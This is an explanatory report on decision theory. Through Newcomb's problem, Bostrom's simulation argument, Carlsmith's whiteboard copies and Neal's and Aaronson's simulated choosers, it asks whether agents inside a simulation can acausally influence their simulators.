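# Acausal influence on simulators through messages inside simulated worlds

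## What does it mean for a simulated agent to influence its simulators?

Acausal influence on simulators is a topic in decision theory, the study of how agents should choose. It concerns whether the choices of agents inside a computer simulation can affect what people outside compute, predict or do. People run simulations to learn from them, so events inside a simulation regularly change what happens outside it. Influence without a causal path is disputed. In such cases, an agent's choice is correlated with what an outsider does, although no signal passes from one to the other. Most of the tools for studying this come from two older debates. One began in 1969 with Newcomb's problem, a puzzle about a chooser and a predictor. The other is about whether human beings might live in a simulation, and it took its present form in 2003.

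### A room, a card and one bit

Suppose a program simulates a room containing an agent, Ines, who has a pen and a blank card. The program computes everything about her, including what she sees, what she remembers and how she weighs her options. She will write one bit on the card, 0 or 1. If she writes 0, a slot in the wall gives her a bar of chocolate worth a dollar to her. Outside the simulation, Omar will give $100 to a hospital if she writes 1 and nothing if she writes 0. Ines knows all this, and she values a dollar for the hospital as much as a dollar of her own.

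Ines is a simulated agent, a decision-maker whose thoughts and actions a program computes as part of a simulation. A simulator is whoever runs the simulated world, or the machine that runs it. In the simplest version, the simulator is Omar. The program tracks much more than the bit, but Omar looks only at the bit, so the bit is the readout, the part of a simulation's state that its simulators inspect or use. If Ines scratches a poem under the table, the poem is stored in the machine's memory but never reaches the readout. Both the poem and the bit can be messages, since a message here is any pattern in a simulated world that someone produces so that a reader inside or outside that world will respond.

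The program is also deterministic, so every run from the same starting state produces the same card. The bit still depends on Ines's deliberation, because the program computes that deliberation to arrive at the bit.

Why would Omar's gift depend on what she writes? Four quite different arrangements fit the story so far.

In the plainest one, Omar runs the program and reads the card. Ines's deliberation is then a pattern of electrical activity in Omar's machine. The activity sets a memory cell, the cell sets some pixels, light from the screen reaches Omar's eye, and he writes a cheque. Ines cannot touch Omar's world, but the hardware that computes her is part of it, so every step is a physical event there. This is ordinary causal influence, in which an action affects its target through a chain of physical events. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) has a similar case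 in which a scribe in Paris watches a calculator and writes down what it shows, and there too the influence is causal.

Suppose instead that on Monday Omar feeds a description of Ines into some other program, which returns the bit she will write, and he makes or withholds his gift that day. The room program runs on Tuesday. What Ines writes on Tuesday cannot cause Monday's gift, yet the two match, and not by coincidence. Yudkowsky and Soares compare a predictor and a chooser to two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe, perhaps of different designs, which both show 7336 when someone enters 6288 + 1048. Two physical systems that compute the same function both depend on that function, a relation they call subjunctive dependence. If a calculator in Paris and another in Tokyo both happen to be pink, that is only a coincidence, because the one in Tokyo would still be pink if the one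 in Paris were green.

A sceptic can answer that this is only a common cause, since both of Omar's programs start from the same description of Ines. That is true in Omar's case, but Yudkowsky and Soares reply that it need not be true in general, since humans and aliens could discover arithmetic independently and build calculators that agree. Either way, no causal chain leads from the pen stroke to the gift, and Ines has to consider this non-causal relation when she picks up the pen.

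Omar might also be in Ines's position. If so, somebody runs a simulated room around him too, he reasons as she does, and whether the hospital gets its $100 depends on the bit he writes on his own card. Neither of them reads the other's card. The standard model is a prisoner's dilemma between psychological twins, who sit in separate rooms and know that they think alike. If both cooperate, each receives $1,000,000. If both defect, each receives $1,000. If only one defects, the defector receives $1,001,000 and the cooperator receives nothing. If Ines and Omar run exactly the same program on the same inputs, their bits must agree. If he merely resembles her, the correlation between their bits is weaker, and it is hard to quantify by how much.

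Finally, Omar may not run a simulation at all and only consider the room as a hypothesis. He has some data, he thinks a program that simulates such a room might explain it, and he decides his gift based on what he expects the agent in the room to write. Perhaps no machine anywhere runs the room. This kind of reasoning can be formalized with the universal prior, a probability distribution over data that weights every program generating the data by two to the power of minus its length in bits. If Omar works through the hypothesis accurately instead of guessing, some of his reasoning repeats Ines's, and the comparison with the calculators applies again.

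The pen stroke can causally affect the hospital only in the reading arrangement. When Omar forecasts the bit, shares the choice or weighs a hypothesis, any influence Ines has is acausal. Acausal influence is a dependence between a choice and an event that the choice does not cause, for example because both result from the same computation. This definition does not settle whether Ines should give up chocolate on Tuesday for the sake of a gift that Omar made or withheld on Monday.

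### Newcomb's problem

Decision theorists have argued over a version of that question for more than half a century. The physicist William Newcomb devised the problem, and Nozick (1969), in *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice*, brought it to philosophers. A chooser faces a transparent box holding $1,000 and an opaque box holding either $1,000,000 or nothing, and may take the opaque box alone or both. A predictor with an excellent record has already set the contents of the opaque box and left. She put in the million if she expected the chooser to take only that box, and nothing if she expected the chooser to take both.

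| | Predictor foresaw one box | Predictor foresaw both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Chooser takes only the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Chooser takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Causal decision theory (CDT) is the view that one should choose the act with the best expected effects. The chooser can no longer change what is in the opaque box. If p is the chance that it is full, taking it alone is worth p × $1,000,000, and taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more, whatever p is. So a follower of CDT takes both.

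Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the view that one should choose the act one would be happiest to learn one had chosen. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, someone who learns they took one box should expect 0.99 × $1,000,000, or $990,000. Someone who learns they took both should expect 0.01 × $1,001,000 plus 0.99 × $1,000, or $11,000. A follower of EDT therefore takes one box. With these payoffs, they would do the same for any predictor with an accuracy above 50.05%.

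Yudkowsky and Soares's functional decision theory (FDT) is the view that one should choose as if fixing the output of one's decision procedure wherever it is computed. The chooser's procedure runs in her own head, and the predictor's model of her stands in for it. When she imagines the procedure returning "one box", she therefore imagines both her act and the prediction changing. Her expected payoffs are the same $990,000 for one box and $11,000 for two, so she too takes one box.

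EDT and FDT agree here for different reasons, and the smoking lesion problem separates them. In that problem, smoking does not cause cancer, but a lesion causes both cancer and a love of smoking. Smoking is worth $1,000 to the agent and escaping cancer is worth $1,000,000. A plain follower of EDT abstains, because smoking would be evidence that she has the lesion. Followers of CDT and FDT both smoke, because the lesion contains no model of the agent and its presence does not depend on her decision. (Some refined versions of EDT also recommend smoking, but those versions recommend taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem too.) EDT and FDT could disagree in the same way about Ines. Suppose the laboratory runs generous agents only in years when its budget is large, and Omar gives to the hospital only in those years, without consulting a card or a forecast. Writing 1 would then be good evidence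 of a gift, but under FDT that would give her no reason to write 1. This seems right, because Omar's giving does not depend on what she decides.

When told that one-boxers end up richer, defenders of CDT usually reply that the problem rewards irrationality, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that one can always build a problem that does this, for instance with a predictor who pays people who pick the alphabetically first option *because* that is their rule. But Newcomb's predictor pays for a predicted act, however the chooser reasons, and anyone can choose that act.

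The dispute is most relevant to simulations when prediction is perfect, because anyone who runs an exact copy of a deterministic agent can predict its choice without error. Some philosophers think certainty turns the problem into a plain choice between $1,000,000 and $1,000. The causal theorist Howard Sobel thought it changes nothing, because the one-boxer, though sure to get her million, would still have had $1,000 more by taking both boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares consider that impossible, since the same function would have to give two different outputs for one input. But comparing options under FDT also requires supposing that a function returns something it does not return. They have no general account of how to reason from such suppositions, and they call working out which things depend on a function's output perhaps the largest open problem for their theory. The meaning of "his result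 would have been 0 had she written 0" is fairly clear if Omar forecasts by running an exact copy of Ines, but it becomes less clear the more his method differs from hers.

According to the Wikipedia article *Newcomb's problem*, 39.0% of philosophers in a 2020 survey took both boxes and 31.2% took one.

The two camps disagree less than this suggests. Yudkowsky (2010) points out in *Timeless Decision Theory* that a causal decision-maker who could commit to taking only one box before the predictor examines her would do so at once, because her commitment would cause the predictor to fill the box. Likewise, if Ines can make a firm resolution on Sunday, before Omar takes his description of her, CDT favours resolving to write 1. The camps disagree only about what Ines should do on Tuesday if she made no such resolution.

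It shrinks further if Ines is unsure which arrangement she is in. Suppose she thinks Omar has probably acted already but might still be waiting to read the card. If he is waiting, her pen stroke causally affects the $100, and that possibility is worth more than a dollar of chocolate once she puts its chance above 1%. If the predictor in Newcomb's problem might instead watch the choice and fill the box afterwards, the corresponding threshold is one in a thousand. A rather small chance of being read can therefore justify much of what people use acausal influence to justify, without settling which theory is right.

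In philosopher Nick Bostrom's Meta-Newcomb problem, which Yudkowsky retells, the predictor moves before the choice about half the time and after it the other half. A second predictor, which has never been wrong, announces that either the chooser will take both boxes and the first predictor will move afterwards, or the chooser will take one box and the first predictor has already moved. An evidential decision-maker takes one box and gets the million. A causal decision-maker can't settle on a choice, because each option gives her a reason to switch to the other. If she is going to take both boxes, the first predictor will move after her, so her choice controls the money and she should take one. If she is going to take one, the money is already in place, so she should take both.

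### Not knowing which agent one is

Ines's doubts about Omar are about what the world contains, but she could also be unsure which person in the world she is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Locating Beliefs* (2022) opens with John Perry's story of following a trail of sugar round a supermarket to find the shopper with the torn sack. He knew that somebody was making a mess before he realised that it was him. David Lewis imagined a purer case, in which two gods know every fact about their world but neither knows which of the two he is. One lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, and the other lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts.

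In this report, self-locating uncertainty means uncertainty about which of several subjectively indistinguishable agents one is. Simulations can easily produce it. If the room program runs on Monday and again on Tuesday, two Ineses look at identical cards with identical memories, and neither could work out what day it is even from a complete description of the laboratory. If the predictor used Monday's run to forecast Tuesday's choice, Ines also can't tell whether she is the simulation that produces the forecast or the chooser whose choice it predicts.

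The best-known argument that ordinary people should have such doubts comes from Bostrom (2003), in *Are you living in a computer simulation?*. He assumes that a sufficiently detailed simulation of a brain would be conscious, and he estimates that simulating the entire mental history of humankind would take about 10^33 to 10^36 operations. A computer with the mass of a planet might perform 10^42 operations a second, so an advanced civilisation could run enormous numbers of these "ancestor-simulations". If n is the average number of them per civilisation that reaches the human level, counting civilisations that run none, then the fraction of people with human-type experiences who live in simulations is n / (n + 1). For example, if one civilisation in a hundred survives long enough to run them, one in a hundred of those is interested, and each interested one runs a million, then n is 100 and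 the fraction is about 99%. Bostrom concludes that at least one of three things is true: almost no civilisations reach the advanced stage, almost none of those that do are interested in running such simulations, or almost all people with human-type experiences are simulated. In the third case, he argues, someone with no information about which group she belongs to should match her credence to the fraction.

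Bostrom divides his credence roughly evenly among the three possibilities, so he gives about a one-in-three chance that we live in a simulation. In *Simulation Expectation*, Thomas (2024) stresses that this is well short of "probably", and that people who do live in a simulation have little evidence about how many unsimulated people there are. His stronger argument supposes that we are not simulated and relies on the expected ratio of simulated to unsimulated people. Even a small chance of an enormous ratio is enough to make that expectation high. Neither argument shows that anyone reads the data from a simulation. Bostrom's simulators have enough computing power to track the beliefs in every human brain, but they could leave nearly all of that data unread.

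### Five assumptions to check

Whether an argument for influence on simulators succeeds depends on determinism, the fidelity of the simulation, observation, the simulators' reasoning, and whether the agent cares about what happens outside the simulation.

If Ines sets her bit by flipping a truly random coin, Omar can read the result on Tuesday, but on Monday he can only guess. Determinism therefore matters far more to acausal influence than to causal influence. It must also be defined carefully when simulators intervene. Bostrom imagines a director who edits the brains of people who notice a glitch, or who rewinds the simulation a few seconds and runs it again. Such a world repeats itself only if the edits count as inputs and are the same each time.

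Fidelity is how closely the computation an outsider relies on matches the agent who chooses. A poor match weakens the dependence but need not eliminate it. If Omar's forecast is right with probability q whichever bit Ines writes, then under EDT or FDT, writing 1 adds (2q − 1) × $100 to the expected gift. That is $98 at 99% accuracy, $20 at 60%, and nothing at 50%. The match has to be good only in the parts of the computation that affect Ines's choice, so Omar's model can be entirely wrong about the dust on the floor if she never considers the dust.

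Observation is necessary when Omar reads the card, and the question is then whether the readout includes the message. When he forecasts, he needs the result of his own calculation and doesn't have to see Tuesday's card. Twins in separate rooms don't observe each other at all.

Influence also depends on what the simulators do with what they learn. In the toy case, Omar follows a fixed rule and Ines knows it, which makes him much easier to influence. If Omar gave to the hospital regardless of the bit, she could not influence his choice, however closely he watched. If he gave only when he thought she had not written the bit to sway him, he would be harder to influence, and Ines would have to reason about his suspicions as well as his rule.

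In Newcomb's problem, it is easy to miss the assumption that the agent cares about the outcome it influences, because the chooser receives the million dollars. Ines will never see the hospital. If she wants only what she can have in the room, and Omar can't pass her anything through the slot in the wall, she should write 0 under all four arrangements according to CDT, EDT and FDT.

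## Can a deterministic agent write a message in a world it cannot touch?

When Omar forecast what Ines would write, she influenced him by only a single bit. Carlsmith (2021) argues in *Can you control the past?* that an agent can sometimes have far more influence. In his example, an agent writes whatever it likes on a whiteboard light-years away without sending anything there.

### Two rooms with a whiteboard each

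The agent is a deterministic AI system that wants money only for itself and does not care about copies of itself. The authorities make a perfect copy, move the two far apart, and run each in a simulation of the same room, with the same whiteboard and markers. Each can press one of two buttons. The first sends $1,000,000 to the other copy, and the second gives $1,000 to the agent that presses it. These are the payoffs of the twins' prisoner's dilemma, but here the twins are identical and see exactly the same things.

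The two copies' boards must agree because the copies and their simulated rooms are deterministic. A deterministic program's next state depends only on its current state and its input. Both copies start in the same state and receive the same first input, so they are in the same state after the first step. If both pick up the red marker, both rooms now contain an agent holding a red marker, and the next input is again the same. The same reasoning applies to every later step, so when one copy has written "up", the other has too, even if they are so far apart that light could not travel between them before both had finished.

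Ines would fail to make the boards differ even if someone offered her ten million dollars to do it. She might count the letters in the last sentence she thought and write "up" if the number is odd, or spin around with her eyes shut and write down the first word she sees. Her copy does the same and gets the same result. If each board holds one letter of the alphabet, there are 676 possible pairs, but only the 26 matching pairs can occur, and Ines can pick any of them.

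Physics need not be deterministic for this to work, because a good computer runs its program reliably even if events inside its chips are partly random. If a stray particle flips a bit in one of the rooms, the boards may differ, and Carlsmith would count that as a malfunction.

He thinks the choice of button is easy. Ines can't end up with $1,001,000 or with nothing, because the copies would have to press different buttons for either to happen. She gets a million if she sends the money and a thousand if she doesn't.

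### Who wrote the message?

Suppose Ines writes "hello, this is a message from your copy" for the other agent to find, then steps back and sees those words on her own board. Carlsmith suggests that three descriptions may all be true at once: her copy wrote to her, she wrote to her copy, and she is alone and writing to herself. He thinks it more accurate to say that both copies are free and will always do the same thing, though each could call the other its puppet.

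The text on each board is a message, since somebody wrote it for a reader. But neither copy sees the board the other wrote on. Each reads an identical text in its own handwriting. Whether a copy can learn anything from that text is a separate question, which matters more when two worlds simulate each other.

Nate Soares, who developed functional decision theory with Yudkowsky, thinks the puzzle comes from the way Carlsmith uses the word "you". In notes to Carlsmith, he argues that if the same algorithm runs in two places and has made the same observations in both, no further fact settles which one is really you. On this view, Ines is in both rooms, and the two hands move together because one agent moves both, so nobody is controlling anything remotely.

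Soares also distinguishes a whole person from the much smaller procedure she uses to make a simple decision. His example is a stag hunt, a game in which two players do best if both hunt the stag, but a player who expects the other to hunt a hare should hunt a hare too. Two people on opposite sides of a room do the same short calculation, reason in the same way about each other, and both hunt the stag. Soares says that neither controls the other, and that their shared calculation determines what both do. If the same two people were asked to draw a picture that would make a child laugh, and promised a bonus if their pictures matched, they would probably miss the bonus, because a drawing depends on many details about a person that the other doesn't share.

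For messages, this disagreement is about more than wording. Ines needs a copy of nearly her whole mind over there to put a sentence of her choice on the far whiteboard, but to determine which button someone presses, she needs only someone who decides by the same procedure. Such people should be far more common. Soares says that he, as a whole person, probably can't control the past, but that his decision procedure can control what comes after each place where it runs. He counts it as running wherever a predictor reasons accurately about it. Carlsmith finds this way of talking coherent and agrees with Soares about which button to press, but he identifies with the whole person. If a creature ten light-years away shared only his decision procedure, it would still feel to him as if he were controlling something else.

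In a comment on Carlsmith's essay, Vladimir Nesov adds that an agent's choice can also determine which copies of it exist. Imagine five rooms, numbered on the outside, where any copy of the agent inside writes a whole number on a blackboard. Someone has predicted what the copies would write and has put them only in rooms whose number is within one of it. If the copies write 3, rooms 2, 3 and 4 are occupied. If they would write 7, all five rooms are empty. Describing this as one copy controlling the others is awkward, because the controlling copy might not exist. Nesov takes this as a reason to think of the agent as the algorithm.

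### Running Monday's copy again

Carlsmith's other case is closer to what simulators do. On Monday someone saves the agent's complete state and fixes the process, including all the inputs, that will carry it to Friday. On Friday the agent makes its choice. Afterwards someone fetches the saved state from a place the agent could not have reached, runs it forward under the same process, and watches it make the same choice.

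Suppose Omar is away on Friday and never sees what Ines writes on her card. On Saturday he takes Monday's file out of a locked drawer, runs it on another machine, reads the bit on the screen, and gives the hospital $100 if it is a 1. Nothing from Friday reached the drawer or the second machine, so Ines's writing did not cause what Omar sees. Yet the bit on his screen is the one she wrote. The gift comes a day after her choice, so acausal influence is not always influence on the past. If Omar had a faster machine and ran the file on Tuesday, he would know the bit three days before she wrote it, and the relation between the two runs would be the same.

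The file and the inputs both have to match. If Omar runs the file on Tuesday and tells Ines the result on Friday, she receives an input that Tuesday's run did not, and she may well do the opposite. He could try to fix this by including the same announcement in Tuesday's run. Then either she does what the announcement says or the story contradicts itself. Carlsmith compares this to a time traveller who sets out to kill his grandfather and must somehow fail.

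On Friday, Ines settles what the file's bytes produce when a computer runs them as far as Friday. Whether she writes 1 or 0, it was true all along that they produce that digit. Carlsmith calls this controlling the past and distinguishes it from changing the past. Changing the contents of a fridge means having milk in it at one time and juice in it later. Ines doesn't change Monday in this sense, because there is only one Monday, and the file holds the same bytes before and after Friday.

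This depends on compatibilism about free will, the view that a choice can be free even though earlier events and the laws of nature determine it. According to a traditional argument against compatibilism, if the past and the laws allow only one act, then a person free to choose between two acts would also be free to choose the past or the laws, and nobody is free to do that. Carlsmith accepts the inference but rejects the claim that nobody has this freedom. Ines is free to write either bit, and only one of the bits fits Monday's file, so in some sense she is free to choose what Monday's file was going to produce. He thinks this is not much stranger than choosing the future in a deterministic world, where the past has already settled the future too. Someone who thinks determinism rules out free choice will not be persuaded, but that person would also have no advice for Ines about ordinary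 choices, such as one about chocolate.

Carlsmith rules out the mixed outcomes because they are impossible, but another commenter on his essay, Dweomite, objects that one of the two matching outcomes is impossible too. Suppose both copies have taken the $1,000. Given the program and its inputs, they could not have done anything else. "If Ines had sent the money, her copy would have too" then starts from a contradiction, and one can prove anything from a contradiction, including that her copy would not have sent it.

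Dweomite is right about the finished run. However, the same reasoning would undermine "if she had flipped the switch, the light would have come on", because a deterministic program that leaves the switch alone could not have flipped it. So the difficulty applies to any advice to a deterministic agent, including causal advice. While Ines is still deliberating, she doesn't know whether both copies will send the money or both will keep it, but she does know that they will do the same thing.

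Dweomite also doubts that anyone could write the case as source code and test it. A short script can run an agent twice and pay out, and an agent that sends the money will collect a million while a second agent that keeps it will collect a thousand. But this compares two different agents. The dispute is about what the second agent would have received if it had sent the money while its program stayed the same, and nobody knows how to write code for that.

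### When the copies are not quite alike

The copying might introduce small errors, or one agent might get a blue hat and the other a red one. Let r be the probability that the copy presses the same button as Ines, and suppose that r is the same whichever button she presses. If she sends the money, she should expect r × $1,000,000. If she keeps it, she should expect $1,000 plus (1 − r) × $1,000,000. A follower of EDT sends the money when

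r × 1,000,000 > 1,000 + (1 − r) × 1,000,000

2r × 1,000,000 > 1,001,000

r > 0.5005.

At r = 0.6, sending is worth $600,000 and keeping is worth $401,000. The threshold is the same as for Newcomb's predictor because the payoffs are the same.

It matters that r is the same for both buttons. Suppose two strangers each send the money 90% of the time, independently. They match 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of the time, but one's choice is no evidence about the other's, so a follower of EDT would keep the $1,000. For a follower of EDT to send the money, the other agent must be more likely to send it if Ines does than if she doesn't, by more than 0.1 percentage points. A follower of FDT also requires the match to come from the same computation running in both places.

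Soares treats an imperfect copy as a mix of a perfect copy and a coin toss. For a choice like this one, a copy that matches 97.5% of the time is equivalent to one that has a 95% chance of being perfect and otherwise tosses a coin. At the threshold of 0.5005, the chance of a perfect copy is only one in a thousand, and that chance of a million dollars is worth exactly the $1,000 that Ines would give up. Everybody agrees that she should keep the $1,000 if the other agent is tossing a coin, and the main theories agree about how to weigh the two cases. Soares concludes that anyone who disagrees with him must disagree about the perfect copy. He says he has sketched a proof of this but has not had a machine check it, and Carlsmith doubts that every percentage can be split this way.

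Messages are much more fragile than choices. "Hello, this is a message from your copy." is 40 characters, including the full stop. If each character on the far board independently matches with probability 0.99, the whole text matches with probability 0.99^40, or about 67%. The chance falls below half at 69 characters and to about 13% at 200. For a 99% chance of getting all 40 characters right, each would have to match with a probability of about 0.99975. A 67% chance that the button matches would still be well above the threshold, so Ines can have an excellent reason to send the money even when noise often spoils the text.

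The assumption of independence is too pessimistic in one way and too optimistic in another. On average only 0.4 of the 40 characters would be wrong, and a reader can usually understand a message with one wrong letter. But each copy also looks at what it has written. If one notices a slip and erases it, the two copies now have different inputs, and nothing keeps their later actions the same. Carlsmith makes a related point about agents who are only playing around. With nothing at stake, they may act on any whim, and even small differences in psychology would soon make two copies act differently. The same two copies might still press the same button when a million dollars is at stake, and the choice should depend on how well they match under those conditions.

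### The causal reply

A defender of CDT can agree that the boards will match, that exact copies will press the same button, and that agents who send the money go home with a million. But she denies that Ines gets the million by pressing her own button.

Suppose Ines has a friend who can see into the other room and wants her to be as rich as possible. (Carlsmith takes this device from Gary Drescher and applies it to Newcomb's boxes.) The friend will tell Ines to take the $1,000 whether or not the copy is sending the million, because she'll get both if it is and would otherwise get nothing if it isn't. Ines knows this before she asks. Why should she ignore the advice, when her friend knows more than she does and wants the same thing?

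The generous copies are richer, but this does not persuade the causal theorist, who says that each was going to receive a million whichever button it pressed and gave up a further $1,000. As with Newcomb's boxes, CDT would favour a binding resolution to be generous made before the copying, but not a generous choice afterwards. In the comments on Carlsmith's essay, dxu notes that a CDT agent that rewrites its own decision procedure will still ignore correlations from before the rewrite.

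The causal theorist answers the objection that the mixed outcomes can't happen with David Lewis's account of what "if Ines had pressed the other button" means. On this account, we imagine a world exactly like the real one until just before she presses. Then a tiny miracle occurs, perhaps one flipped bit in the machine that runs her, and she presses the other button, after which the laws of nature hold again. The miracle doesn't affect a machine light-years away, so her copy does what it was always going to do. The causal theorist agrees that no such miracle will happen, but she thinks imagining one is still the right way to ask what difference the button makes.

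Carlsmith replies that this leads Ines to choose by numbers she doesn't believe. Suppose she starts out 99% confident that her copy will keep the money. CDT then values sending at $10,000 and keeping at $11,000. Yet if she sends the money, she should expect a million, because her copy is certain to send it too. This objection is strong, though a causal theorist will say the numbers were never meant as forecasts. Carlsmith admits that he has no deep answer to the standard defences of taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem, and he isn't very attached to calling one choice there the only rational one. He finds it much harder to take seriously someone who would keep the $1,000 when facing an exact copy. Other writers try to show that CDT itself recommends sending the money if the agent is uncertain which copy she is. That defence belongs with cases where the predictor simulates the agent.

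### Betting on the past

In his book *Evidence, Decision and Causality*, the philosopher Arif Ahmed describes a case with no copies and no predictor, which he calls Betting on the Past. Bob has a slip of paper in his pocket with a proposition P written on it, and Alice must take one of two bets.

| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 | Alice wins $10 | Alice loses $1 |
| Bet 2 | Alice wins $1 | Alice loses $10 |

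Bob then reveals that P is the claim that the past causes Alice to take Bet 2. Alice is confident that her choice is free and that the past determines it.

P seems to be about the past, which she can't affect. If q is her probability for P, under CDT Bet 1 is worth 10q − (1 − q) dollars, or 11q − 1, and Bet 2 is worth q − 10(1 − q), or 11q − 10. Bet 1 is therefore worth $9 more whatever q is. But if she takes Bet 1, the past did not cause her to take Bet 2, so P is false and she loses a dollar. If she takes Bet 2, P is true and she wins a dollar, so a follower of EDT takes Bet 2.

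Alice is in much the same position as Ines on Friday, with the whole past of the world in place of Monday's file. Ahmed gives a more exact version in *Causal Decision Theory is false*, where the bettor raises her hand to take Bet 1 or lowers it to take Bet 2. P is now the proposition that the state of the world on Christmas Day, 10 million BC, together with the actual laws of nature, determines that she lowers her hand. On Lewis's account the miracle comes just before her hand moves, so the state of the world on that Christmas Day is the same whichever bet she takes, and CDT still favours Bet 1. Yet she can win $10 only if the past and the laws determine that she lowers her hand and she raises it anyway. Otherwise she loses a dollar every time she takes the bet. Ahmed concludes that taking Bet 1 amounts to betting that the laws of nature are about to break, when she is certain that they won't.

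Ahmed thinks this case is harder to dismiss than Newcomb's problem, because plenty of sensible people believe in both determinism and free choice, while few believe in a predictor who is never wrong. He reports that everyone he has tried the case on, in seminars and in pubs, prefers Bet 2. Even the defenders of CDT did, though they insisted that their theory does not really recommend Bet 1.

The difficulty remains if the laws are probabilistic, as in another version Ahmed describes. One option pays $3 if some proposition about the distant past is true and costs $1 if it is false. The other pays $1 if it is true and costs $3 if it is false. Suppose the laws make the proposition 20% likely for someone who takes the first option and 80% likely for someone who takes the second. The first option is $2 better whether the proposition is true or false, so CDT favours it. But people who take it lose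 20 cents on average, while people who take the second gain 20 cents on average.

Wolfgang Schwarz defends the causal side in *Fixing the Past and the Laws (EDC, ch.5)*. He thinks two features of Bob's story make Bet 2 look better than it should. First, as Bob words it, P is false if Alice takes Bet 1, so she can make P false by her choice, and CDT itself recommends Bet 2. Second, if Bob finds out whether P is true by watching which bet she takes, the payment depends on her act, which she controls. Schwarz removes both features by making the outcome depend only on the state of the world thousands of years ago. He thinks the case then looks like Newcomb's problem, with the ancient state in the role of the prediction, and he leans weakly towards the choice that corresponds to Bet 1. He is also tempted to say that there is no fact about what the agent should do.

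A companion case of Ahmed's troubles Schwarz more. An agent who wants only to speak the truth must affirm or deny a deterministic theory for which she has strong evidence. CDT seems to recommend denying it, but Schwarz agrees with Ahmed that she should affirm it. Most versions of CDT, and EDT too, value an option by what the agent should expect on the supposition that she takes it. Elga (2021), in *Confession of a causal decision theorist*, proves that no such decision theory can recommend both affirming the deterministic theory and making the causal theorist's choice in a bet on the past.

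## If a prediction is made by simulating you, does your choice cause it?

Unlike Alice, who could be sure that the past she was betting on was over, someone facing Newcomb's boxes can't always tell whether the predictor has already made its prediction. If it predicts her choice by simulating her, she might be the simulation it is still running.

Suppose Omar is the predictor. On Monday he runs a program that simulates Ines, the room and both boxes, and watches which boxes the simulated Ines takes. If she takes only the opaque box, he puts $1,000,000 in the actual one. Otherwise he leaves it empty. On Tuesday he offers the actual boxes to the Ines outside the simulation. The two have the same memories and see the same things, so neither can tell which she is. Assume for now that both want the outside Ines to end up with as much money as possible.

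### The threshold of 1 in 1001

If Ines is the simulated one, Omar hasn't filled the box yet. Her choice is an event in his computer, the computer shows him the result, and he acts on what he sees. This is ordinary causal influence, just as it was when he read her card. If she is the outside Ines, the box is already full or empty, and her choice determines only whether she gets the extra $1,000. In *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, the statistician Radford Neal (2026) works out what the outside chooser receives in each case.

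| | Ines is outside; the simulated one took one box | Ines is outside; the simulated one took both | Ines is simulated; the outside one takes one box | Ines is simulated; the outside one takes both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ines takes one box | $1,000,000 | $0 | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| Ines takes both | $1,001,000 | $1,000 | $0 | $1,000 |

Whatever the other Ines does, taking one box costs $1,000 if this Ines is outside and gains $1,000,000 if she is simulated. Let c be her credence that she is simulated. A follower of CDT takes one box when

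c × 1,000,000 > (1 − c) × 1,000

c × 1,001,000 > 1,000

c > 1/1001.

Neal sets c at one half, which makes taking one box better by $499,500, but it is better at any credence above 1/1001. Suppose Omar simulates only one chooser for every thousand who play, and judges the rest by their handwriting. A chooser who can't tell whether she is simulated then has a credence of 1/1001 that she is, and taking one box is as good as taking both. If everyone takes one box, the thousand choosers outside the simulation give up $1,000 each, or $1,000,000 in total, and the simulated one brings somebody the same amount.

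This threshold is slightly lower than the one in a thousand that applies when Omar might watch the choice and fill the box afterwards. In that case, someone who takes both boxes still keeps the $1,000, whereas a simulated Ines who takes both gets nothing that anyone outside the simulation can spend.

EDT also favours taking one box. If the two Ineses make the same choice with probability R, Neal finds that taking one box is better by R × $999,000, which is nearly twice the causal figure when R is close to 1. The difference arises because EDT treats her choice as evidence about what the other Ines does. When R is 0.5, her choice provides no such evidence, and the two figures agree.

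### Who thought of it first

Neal (2006), in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*, says he wrote a paper on the idea about twenty years earlier, but the philosophy journal *Mind* rejected it. He credits the computer scientist Scott Aaronson and a blogger called Count Iblis with finding it independently in 2005, Aaronson in a November blog post and Count Iblis in December.

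David Lewis wrote in 1979 that a good way to predict whether he would take his thousand was to build a replica of him and watch what it did. Neal finds it strange that Lewis and other philosophers described such predictors without noticing that the chooser might be the replica.

In *Dude, it's like you read my mind*, Aaronson defines "you" as anything that suffices to predict your future behaviour. He argues that predicting this one choice is as hard as predicting everything else about a person. A chooser could decide by counting the letters in the name of her old summer camp, so a reliable predictor must know about the camp, and about anything else she might think of. He calls such a prediction "you-complete", after the problems in computer science whose solution would solve every other problem in their class. It follows that the predictor runs a copy of the chooser, that she can't know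 whether she is the copy, and that she should take one box. Aaronson liked the result because he could take the million and still believe that the future doesn't affect the past.

One reader suggested that a simulated chooser should take one box so that the real chooser could take both. Aaronson answered that the real chooser will also take only one, because she is just as unsure whether she is real or simulated and acts on that doubt in the same way.

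### If the simulated chooser cares only about herself

In the comments under his post, Aaronson says that a simulated chooser still aims to maximise the real-world chooser's earnings. Carlsmith drops that assumption. Suppose each Ines wants money only for herself, and Omar will switch the simulation off as soon as he has his answer. If she is simulated, nothing she does will make her richer, so only the possibility that she is outside affects her decision. Carlsmith supposes she thinks she is equally likely to be simulated or outside, and is 99% confident that the other Ines takes both boxes. Under CDT, taking one box is then worth $5,000 and taking both is worth $5,500. A follower of EDT still takes one box.

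Neal accepts that a completely indifferent simulation would bring back the usual disagreement, but he finds such indifference bizarre and doubts that it is coherent. The two Ineses have nearly identical thoughts, and neither is sure that she isn't the other. He adds that a person's identity changes from minute to minute, so someone who cared only about "me" in this narrow sense would have no reason to care about her own future either.

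Carlsmith anticipated this kind of appeal. He replies that making it means objecting to what the agent wants, which decision theorists don't usually do. He is right that a theory of choice should give good advice to selfish people too. But the difficulty arises only if the agent is almost completely selfish. Suppose Ines thinks she is as likely to be simulated as not, and values a dollar for the outside Ines at only a fifth of a cent of her own. Then taking one box is worth $2,000 to her if she is simulated and costs her $1,000 if she isn't. Neal also pointed out in 2006 that the difficulty disappears if she always meant to give the money to charity.

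### If the predictor does not run a simulation

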